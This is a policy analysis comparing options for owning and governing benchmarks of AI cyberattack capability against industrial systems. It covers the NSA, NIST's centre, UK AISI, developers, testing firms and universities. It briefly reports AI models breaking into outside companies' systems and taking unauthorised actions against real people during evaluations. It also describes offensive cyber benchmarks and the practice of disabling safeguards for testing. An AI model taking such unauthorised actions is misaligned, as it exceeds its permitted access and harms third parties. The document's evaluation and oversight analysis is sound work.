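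The order also doesn't cover what happens when the developer updates the model in July. Two versions of Mythos Preview got opposite results on Cooling Tower within weeks, so a designation based on one version could soon be wrong.

### What has happened since June

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline for the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework is unclassified but not public. It had still not been released on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

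The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Meta seems to have joined late, since the White House was still pressing it in June to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *White House calls on Meta to submit AI models for review*). The list does not show which companies have handed over a model. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not name the companies involved or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully running.

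"All the models" also goes further than the framework, which leaves out open-weight models. The NSA can download and test these without permission, and the order's benchmark clause covers "AI models" without restriction. But under the reported definition, an open-weight model could not be a covered frontier model however well it scored. This is a serious gap for infrastructure because attackers can download the same models and run them without supervision. In the Frenos tests, one open-weight model planned industrial attacks more successfully than three models the researchers considered frontier.

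Some reviews went ahead without the framework. According to Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the government worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. By contrast, the administration issued a directive restricting access to Anthropic's models ten days after the order and three days after the company launched Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Forlini writes that the export controls effectively took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on security. The administration used other powers to do this, so it did not breach the order's ban on licensing, but developers would probably consider the episode when deciding whether to volunteer their next models.

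The latest reports suggest that the NSA is already doing more than the order describes. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei doesn't name the models or the tests they took, but also reports that the administration asked AI companies to pause work that might help to break encryption. The NSA has since said that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

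If VandeHei is right, the United States has something close to the approval process that the order says it does not authorise. None of these reports mentions a test on an industrial control system.

### The case for the NSA

The best argument for the NSA is that it knows what foreign attackers do. Public catalogues such as MITRE's can include only techniques that somebody has reported openly. An intelligence agency may also know which equipment a foreign government has been studying, and could write tasks to match. The test would then cover the attacks that utilities most need to worry about. But tasks based on secret intelligence would have to stay secret, so a developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning which skill was responsible.

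Another advantage is that security agencies have secure facilities, which looked more important after several accidents in mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies. Nolan reports that a Meta model broke into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, after a contractor mistakenly gave it internet access. UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

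In an industrial test, a similar accident could lead a model instructed to attack a simulated waterworks to target a real one. A physically isolated government network would make that very unlikely and would also protect the held-out tasks. But isolation doesn't require an intelligence agency, since Booz Allen isolated its testbed too.

The NSA also employs skilled attackers. Budd's letter calls its cybersecurity expertise "world-class", and VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by using them in attacks. VandeHei's claim is hard to check and may be too strong, since CAISSI also tests leading models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May CAISSI, then called CAISI, signed agreements covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the NSA does have recent practice. Defense One,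 citing *The New York Times*, reports that the agency has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

These are mostly skills in breaking into networks. A test on a water plant also needs people who understand the physical process. The NSA may employ some, but most of those in government probably work at or with the Energy Department's laboratories.

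### One agency in several roles

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes the most detailed criticism of the arrangement. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation". An error in the benchmark could go unnoticed because nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch it.

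On the text alone, this is slightly overstated, because three agencies build the benchmark and the NSA director must consult several officials before deciding. But the three officials the order names (the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA) already help to build the benchmark or advise on it. All three work for the same administration, and none is assigned to check the result independently.

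A classified benchmark is also likely to contain errors, and far fewer people would be able to find them. Published tests have had several, including CritBench's mismatched averages and the router mistake in UK AISI's Zero Energy range. Each of these was found because somebody could inspect the records.

The NSA is also a customer, which Liu's criticism doesn't address. Kosiba said that the agency would "take advantage of" its access, and under a separate directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies are to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. A model with the skill to endanger a foreign power grid could also endanger an American one, and an agency with an interest in using that skill abroad may not be the best judge of how much to say about the danger at home. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, has also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic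 over restrictions on military use. There's no public evidence that any of this has influenced a designation, though under the present rules such evidence would not be public.

Other critics focus on public accountability. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts and experts can eventually review. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill for civilian oversight of advanced AI, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency". Smaller developers have a commercial complaint, because the three companies that commented on the draft also have the most to gain if buyers come to prefer government-reviewed models.

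Some of these objections would apply to any secret test. Liu's is more specific, and so are the proposed remedies.

### Liu's two remedies

Liu first proposes that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before the government authorises it.

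These centres don't depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. This is an improvement on FedRAMP, where cloud companies pay their own assessors.

They would be much less independent of the agencies they are supposed to check. Liu counts their existing working relationships with those agencies as an advantage, and they do help with speed. But all four depend on the Defense Department for their core funding, and the NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so an assessor there would be reviewing its own sponsor's judgment. The other three are better placed, but they would still take a risk by telling their main customer that its benchmark is broken. The arrangement would work better if the assessors also sent their findings to someone outside the department, such as the National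 Cyber Director or the congressional intelligence committees.

Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That removes months of preparation but doesn't lengthen the 30-day window. If an assessor needed ten of those days to examine the evidence, there would be time for 31 attempts on a single physical plant instead of 46, and the margin of error would grow from about 14 percentage points to 18. FedRAMP isn't an encouraging precedent, since its approvals have often taken many months.

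Most of the delay is avoidable, because the assessors don't have to examine every model. Between releases, they could audit the benchmark itself, checking that the tasks test what they are supposed to, that the scoring program can't be gamed, and that a second team with the same harness gets the same result on a model already on the market. For new models, they could review a sample of decisions afterwards. A developer whose model was wrongly judged to have crossed the threshold would have to wait for a correction, but no release would have to wait for the assessors. This seems a better use of the assessors for a test that is supposed to run within 30 days.

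The list of candidates also includes none of the Energy Department's laboratories, which leaves a gap for industrial systems, although MITRE could check the benchmark's coverage against its own catalogue of industrial attack techniques. Liu offers the four candidates as examples, so the government could add a laboratory, but the Defense Department would need the Energy Department's agreement.

The second remedy is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. Applicants could then see why they did or didn't qualify, and outsiders could see whether the government had applied the rules evenly. NIST would have to write the criteria only once, so they would not delay any model. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the classified tasks.

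These criteria are hard to write well. A rule requiring partners to have round-the-clock security staff would exclude most of the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order mentions. Criteria based on function could admit a company that maintains control software for hundreds of small waterworks, so those utilities would benefit without each needing access to a powerful model. But such criteria could also be too loose and admit firms that meet the definition but can't keep a model secure.

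Published criteria would also bring in a civilian agency, but only to write the rules. Developers and the government would still choose the partners, and a rejected utility could not appeal unless the criteria allowed it. The criteria also wouldn't make the benchmark more accurate. If the NSA's tasks missed the attacks that matter to water plants, even fairly chosen partners would receive a badly measured model. Publishing criteria is still the easier remedy to adopt, since it costs little and takes no authority away from the NSA. The assessors would do more to catch mistakes in the test, but the Defense Department would have to appoint them to examine one of its own agencies.

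## Ownership by a civilian standards body

NIST's usual work is measurement that other people can check. For example, a chemistry laboratory can buy a NIST reference sample to check whether its instruments read correctly. A benchmark run this way would have a published method, a standard harness and known scores for a few reference models, so a second team could repeat the test and compare results. Only cleared officials can do this with the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

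A standards body's weakness is that it has little power over anyone. NIST, for example, can't make a company submit a model for testing or delay a release.

### The centre's job

NIST's testing centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* is still the fullest account of its duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, assesses foreign models, and develops test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It became CAISSI after President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September.

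The word "unclassified" in the centre's job description probably rules out industrial benchmark tasks based on secret intelligence about what foreign attackers are planning. The centre is also supposed to be industry's main point of contact in government and to resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies, so it might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a large developer.

### DualChem

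On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for governments and businesses, released DualChem, its first benchmark with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be put to harmless or harmful use. The test measures how accurately models answer, how much they would help a novice, and where their safeguards fall short.

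Scale asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 models on them and announced the results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the data are held out and that the government must analyse the results and make any policy decisions. Fenkell did not say who holds the questions or whether either partner can publish without the other's consent. A shared test would need to settle both points in writing, because whoever holds the tasks can in practice decide who takes the test.

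The typical model answered about half of DualChem's 600 questions correctly, and the best about 67%. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error at a 50% score is about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 for CritBench's 81 tasks, so DualChem can separate a strong model from an average one. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

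The partners work under a cooperative research and development agreement, which they announced in February 2025. Under federal law, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement, but it can't pay the company. The law also allows the partners to keep the resulting information confidential for up to five years, which is useful for held-out tasks.

An industrial benchmark could borrow some of this arrangement.

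| Job | DualChem | An industrial version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | The government chose chemistry | The government could choose a sector, ideally with its operators |
| Writing the tasks | Experts curated 600 questions | Control engineers and process specialists would have to design working systems as well as questions |
| Hosting | A set of held-out questions | Simulated networks, licensed software and physical equipment |
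| Running | Scale tested about 30 models | Each model would need tools, many attempts and resets between them |
| Judging | Accuracy and safeguards, with expert ratings of risk | Checks on what the equipment did |
| Releasing | Scale announced the results | The partners would need rules for results that point to a real weakness |

DualChem's focus on ambiguous requests would carry over especially well to industrial systems. Both a maintenance engineer replacing a sensor and an intruder have good reason to ask how to silence an alarm. An industrial version could measure whether models handle such questions sensibly, without access to a real plant.

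Like the Frenos planning tests, it could not show whether a model can carry out an attack. Fenkell said that Scale could build more such benchmarks "over and over again across any domains". That is believable for question sets, but much less so for tests involving waterworks. Even DualChem arrived 20 months after the partners announced their agreement. The partners may have spent much of that time on other work, but an industrial test that took as long could be out of date before its first use.

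The centre is also working on how to measure "uplift", the improvement in what a person can do with a model's assistance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for public comment on a draft about uplift. Researchers usually measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model. This method would suit tests of industrial attacks in which a human already has access to the network and needs advice about the equipment, but it would be expensive because both groups would need enough participants and a safe system to work on.

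### A platform built on reserved data

NIST's other testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Some industrial testing would fit this design with little change. In 60 of CritBench's 81 tasks, a model reads configuration files or recorded network traffic. NIST could collect similar files from many kinds of plant, remove anything that identifies the site, and reserve them for testing. This would cost far less than building the plants and cover a wider range of utilities, because a file from a small rural waterworks needs no more storage than one from a large city. The other 21 tasks need a device that responds, so they would need a different platform.

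NIST also has people whose work is closer to this subject than AITE's genomics tests are. In August NIST (2026) announced that it would run two projects under the Genesis Mission, a national AI programme, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. Those centres would be natural partners for CAISSI on an industrial benchmark, though NIST has not announced one.

A developer that ran the test on its own servers could keep the questions and train on them later. NIST would need an agreement that developers won't keep the questions, a supply of new ones, or a secure place where it could run the models itself.

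### Testing Kimi K3 with Britain

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their joint findings on 23 July, a week after the release, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

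The two tests used have different owners. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. The Last Ones, owned by UK AISI, tests a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The table also includes GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and uses the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

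| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, the leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best two American models had finished it six and seven times. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 40%, and six in ten with 31% to 83%, so the average number of steps completed is better evidence of the gap.

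The institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Turning off safeguards on a closed model presumably requires the developer's help, which is one reason the centre's voluntary agreements matter.

The assessment also used a method that industrial testing badly needs. The centre combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A 400-point rise in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so in a simple version of the model

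odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. A model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's overall score was based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'.

NIST could use a few shared reference models to put CritBench and Cooling Tower on such a scale, even though the two have no tasks in common. But using a single scale means treating hacking as one skill. A separate industrial scale would be safer, because a model can be excellent at attacking offices and mediocre at attacking plants, and averaging the two would hide the plant score that a water utility wants.

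Neither government had to give up a test for the joint assessment. Britain already had the range, Carnegie Mellon had published the exploit tasks, and the institutes only had to agree on how to use them. This approach looks much easier than creating a jointly owned benchmark, but it limited the institutes to existing tests, and the published assessment includes nothing on industrial systems.

### The restrictions of June 2026

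On 9 June, six weeks before the Kimi K3 assessment, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises his report, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials objected that the order was giving a new group work that the centre already did.

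Later accounts often describe the pause as a ban. In a letter on 26 June, Senator Budd's office referred to an order to "cease" publication and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". The office noted that the centre's public reports had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The distinction between a pause and a ban matters because a pause tied to the executive order could have ended when the White House finished its testing framework in early August.

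There seems to have been no announcement that it did. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was still asking the Commerce Secretary why the administration had blocked the reports. He also complained that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models omitted propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the centre to study them.

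Publications since June suggest that the restriction is partial. The centre has published the Kimi K3 assessment and the draft on uplift, and Scale has released DualChem, so methods and at least some findings on Chinese models can be published. It is unclear whether reports devoted to American models can be. Under its first name, the centre ran a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart and announced it, but it does not appear to have published anything similar since the pause.

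The White House could block the results of an industrial benchmark in the same way. If it can stop the centre's reports with an unpublished instruction, a utility can't count on seeing next year's results, whatever the centre promised when the utility agreed to help.

### Money, staff and influence

Congress has never written the centre's duties into law. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies was legally obliged to listen to the centre. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government took them off the market, but its findings had little apparent influence on the decision.

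The federal AI security center had about $15 million for the year. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and Transformer counts another $5 million from a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. This is probably enough to run many tests. UK AISI quotes $85 for a full-length attempt on one of its cyber ranges, so ten attempts by each of 30 models would cost about $25,000. The larger expenses are staff to write and maintain the tasks, and any physical plant.

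The centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment at OpenAI. But it has struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April after four days, and Chris Fall left in July after three months, so NIST's director was running the centre in August. Maintaining a benchmark requires unpopular decisions, such as retiring a task that a developer's latest model does well on, and a temporary director is in a weak position to make them.

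### What a statute would change

The bill that has moved furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction, and AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. If neither the full House nor the Senate takes up the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it.

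The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the centre make voluntary agreements for both classified and unclassified evaluations. The centre could then use secret tasks, which would remove one of the NSA's advantages. It would also have to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, while the threshold under the executive order is secret. Its director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would have to consult the Energy Department, which the executive order does not name.

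The bill allows but does not require the director to publish an evaluation, so the White House could still pressure the director to withhold one. Information that a company provides would stay confidential unless the company consented to its release. It is unclear whether this would cover a score, which the centre produces itself but could not produce without access to the company's model.

The bill authorises $20 million a year, only $5 million more than the centre had in 2026, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 experts the centre could hire outside normal pay rules. The centre's legal authority would expire after five years, while an industrial controller bought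 for a test plant would normally last at least ten.

Other bills overlap with this one.

- In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would also establish the centre in law, according to Senator Young's office (2026). The U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026) shows that it went to the Commerce Committee on 26 February. It would create testbeds with the national laboratories, which could help with industrial equipment. But Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) recalls that Ted Cruz, who now chairs that committee, was among the Republicans who resisted adding an earlier version to the 2024 defence bill.
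- The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the centre would also certify the private firms that audit AI developers, which would bring it closer to being a regulator. Transformer thought the draft had little chance in this Congress because it would override many state laws.
- Obernolte and others introduced part of that agenda in July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits and incident reports.

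The White House may change the centre's role before Congress does. In October it launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own safety and security standards body. The companies being tested could then write some of the standards behind the tests.

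### A national computing facility as host

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose separating ownership from hosting. They object to judging a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, as with the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order, because small specialised systems can be dangerous below any such threshold and governments can easily give up the threshold in negotiations. They want thresholds based on what systems can do, with benchmarks that evaluators keep updating.

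The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers and students computing power and data, would host the tests. Gupta and Reddie propose adding a secure section, "NAIRR Secure", cut off from outside networks. Developers would place their models there, and the NIST centre would write the benchmarks, supply the harness and govern the tests. If the results showed that a dangerous task had become possible on cheaper hardware, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds.

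Running the classified benchmark in a neutral facility would keep the developer's staff from seeing the tasks, without requiring the testers to take the model to an intelligence agency. Gupta and Reddie also want the owner to publish aggregate results and explain how it builds each benchmark, with narrow redactions for security, and to include independent researchers and civil society in governance.

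Developers might still refuse to hand over their most valuable files, since nothing obliges them to. Gupta and Reddie would require companies to show that advanced capabilities don't materially increase risk before deploying or exporting them, but H.R. 9363 gives the centre no regulatory power. If a company gave the centre information, the bill would also bar governments from using it to regulate that company's related activities. That could stop governments from tying the benchmark to a threshold, which the proposal depends on.

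A computing facility could host only part of the industrial testing. It could run thousands of simulated substations, but a real controller needs a physical site, and connecting it from another site would complicate the isolation. Gupta and Reddie's example of a cyber benchmark, finding and exploiting flaws in a collection of vulnerable code, needs no such equipment. They also acknowledge that a central facility could become a bottleneck and favour whoever has privileged access to it. Relying on a single physical plant would worsen the bottleneck.

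NAIRR may soon have a firmer legal basis, since the House Science Committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to establish it permanently. The bill is meant to widen access to computing power for research, so a sealed facility for testing companies' secret models would be a considerable change of purpose.

### The British arrangement

Like its American counterpart, UK AISI has no regulatory powers and depends on companies' cooperation, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety information for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from the American centre.

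Money explains part of this. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding, which would put UK AISI's funding close to $90 million a year. UK AISI has also had time to build up its tests, having evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute's connections probably matter as much. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Through such connections, people who know what foreign attackers do can help a civilian body choose its test tasks, and that body can still publish the scores. In the United States, by contrast,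 Executive Order 14409 gives the security agencies the authority and NIST an advisory role.

The British arrangement relies heavily on particular people and on the goodwill of ministers, so a change of government could weaken it quickly. GCHQ also conducts offensive operations, which raises the same conflict of interest as at the NSA, although GCHQ does not decide which models count as dangerous. The American government has more agencies with a claim to the subject, so an American body organised like the institute would not have the same influence.

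The United States could adopt the division of labour without a new law. Since June 2025, the NIST centre has been instructed to develop evaluation methods with the intelligence agencies. NSA staff could suggest attacks for an industrial benchmark, and NIST engineers could turn them into unclassified tasks that reveal nothing about where the suggestions came from.

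## Ownership by companies, universities and consortia

Only one of the main public tests of AI attacks on industrial systems, UK AISI's Cooling Tower, belongs to a government. Universities and security companies own the rest. Private owners can start without a statute or an executive order, and they can usually hire faster than an agency. But they need funding, and it sometimes comes from a company whose models they test.

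### AI developers

A developer that owns a test can run it whenever its model changes, long before outsiders get access. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described how it built one in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. From these and other records of break-ins, they picked seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They split the attacks into stages and looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or expertise. A model could let many more people carry out an attack by removing a bottleneck, but would change little by speeding up an easy stage. At a waterworks, the bottleneck might be working out which pump matters and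 how the safety system will react.

The 50 test tasks came from Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, solved 11 of them, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and at larger scale.

That score was out of date within eight months. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had expected this and had already developed 13 harder tasks with the same firm. Each simulates a whole multi-stage attack, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none. Models have since improved a great deal, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy show.

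Google counts a task as solved if a single attempt succeeds, and it allows between 10 and 200 attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 2%, that chance is 18% with 10 attempts and 98% with 200. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to know the worst its model could do, since attackers can often keep trying too. At a plant, though, the first hundred failures might trip an alarm or break a pump, so the rule makes less sense there.

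The two sets of tasks also led to different conclusions. On the old set, Gemini 3 Pro passed Google's alert threshold, a sign that a model may be nearing a dangerous level of skill. Google took the model's zero on the new set as confirmation that it had not reached that level. Google had defined the level, helped to write the tasks, run them and judged the results, and it released few details of the new set. This doesn't mean that Google was wrong. In two cases where the model had solved a hard task through an unintended shortcut, Google's experts counted the success, which made the model look more dangerous. But outsiders couldn't check whether the 13 new tasks were a sensible standard for judging danger. Google updated its safety framework in April 2026, and a review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment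 with little outside accountability.

For its risk analysis, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including some on critical national infrastructure, and asked experts what each stage had cost. But its test tasks cover four general skills (reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden), and a model could do well on all four without any knowledge of industrial protocols.

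### Testing firms

A specialist firm can give the same test to several developers' models, so their scores are easier to compare than scores from each developer's own test. Irregular does this with a benchmark described in *CyScenarioBench*. The firm studies real break-ins and turns them into attack trees, which map the steps open to an attacker and what each step requires. It then builds new networks on which models can try those steps. The networks have websites, internal wikis, defensive monitoring and simulated employees who may fall for a trick.

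The benchmark has three levels. The lowest tests one skill, the middle a sequence of steps, and the highest a full campaign with several possible routes, some of which lead nowhere. Irregular wants to know whether a model can recover from its mistakes and whether it could guide an unskilled person through a whole attack.

Some developers already use the benchmark, although Irregular keeps all the scenarios private. This secrecy protects against contamination, but few people outside the firm can check the scenarios for mistakes. The scenarios also seem to cover only office networks.

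AI developers pay Irregular to test their models, so a customer that dislikes its score could hire another firm. Irregular also benefits when developers decide that older benchmarks are obsolete, because it introduces its own benchmarks by making that case, though it is right about many of the older ones. Irregular supplied Google's tasks as well, so several developers may depend on one firm's idea of what an attack looks like.

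Irregular's newer benchmark, described in *FrontierCyber*, is closer to what an industrial test needs. Models attack real phones, routers, databases and other software with no planted flaws. Every model has the same objective and starting position, and a hidden marker proves whether it succeeded. Irregular keeps the devices in racks and resets them between runs. It plans to add embedded systems (small computers built into other equipment), a category that includes industrial controllers.

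Tests that use real systems are hard to score. Nobody knows beforehand how hard it will be to break into a system, so Irregular estimates the difficulty and corrects the estimate after models have tried. Suppliers also patch their products, and flaws become public, so Irregular compares models only if they were tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. This requires retesting the old models alongside each new one. An industrial owner would have less trouble with patches, since many controllers go years without one, but would still have to deal with flaws becoming public.

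Booz Allen takes a more public approach with its Cyber Weapon Index, which names and ranks models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) explains the calculation:

index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain attainment score) / 2.

The vulnerability research score measures how well a model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code. The kill chain attainment score measures how far the model gets through the seven stages of a break-in, from scouting the network to taking administrative control of it. Each model attempts the break-in with and without stolen credentials. Booz Allen checks the results against network traffic and security logs, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming success. In the first rankings, Claude Mythos came top with an overall score of 80, the average of its two scores, 74 and 86.

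The average can hide what a utility most needs to know. Two models tied on 38 in those rankings.

| Model | Finding flaws | Breaking in | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control of the network |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |

A water company worried about intruders with a stolen password should be much more concerned about Muse Spark. The score for finding flaws is also imprecise because it came from only two programs, a small one with a planted flaw and a large software library with a real one. Eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding flaws.

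Booz Allen (2026) published its first rankings in September and revised them on 28 October, when it added 12 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first after gaining full control of the test network in every attempt. Earlier rankings stay online so readers can see what has changed. An asterisk marks models that refused to attack, as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 did when Booz Allen lacked special access from their developers. Their scores therefore partly reflect what Booz Allen had permission to do. The firm can publish without a developer's approval, but its tests depend on the access each developer grants.

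Booz Allen sells technology and services to American defence, civilian and national security agencies. Its report recommends a national programme for testing models, binding deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they can withstand AI attacks, and faster work on AI for both attack and defence. The firm could bid for much of this work, so it stands to gain if officials find its "Cyber Weapon Index" alarming. It also chose the index's test network and weights, and the index's name is not neutral. The recommendations may still be good.

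The test network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts. The final stage is administrative control of that network, but someone attacking a factory would still have to attack the machinery itself. Booz Allen could also measure that step, since it owns the factory testbed in Virginia, but the index includes no score from the testbed.

### Universities

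Universities have no AI models of their own to protect, and academics build their careers on publishing, so the tasks, code and mistakes in their tests tend to be open to inspection. A university, KIT, also produced CritBench, the most detailed public test of substation skills.

University-owned tests could go unmaintained if the grant runs out or the doctoral student who wrote the harness takes a job elsewhere, quite possibly at an AI company. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of this ending a cyber benchmark, but cases would be hard to find because such projects usually fade without an announcement. The best-known funding scare in the field involved CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, which is not a university project.

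Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that a Stanford team published in 2024, declined in a different way. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have all cited it in connection with cyber risk. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos was the first model to complete every task (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee). The tasks can still check whether a small model has basic skills, but the benchmark is saturated for the best models. This can happen even if a benchmark's original team stays, unless somebody writes harder tasks.

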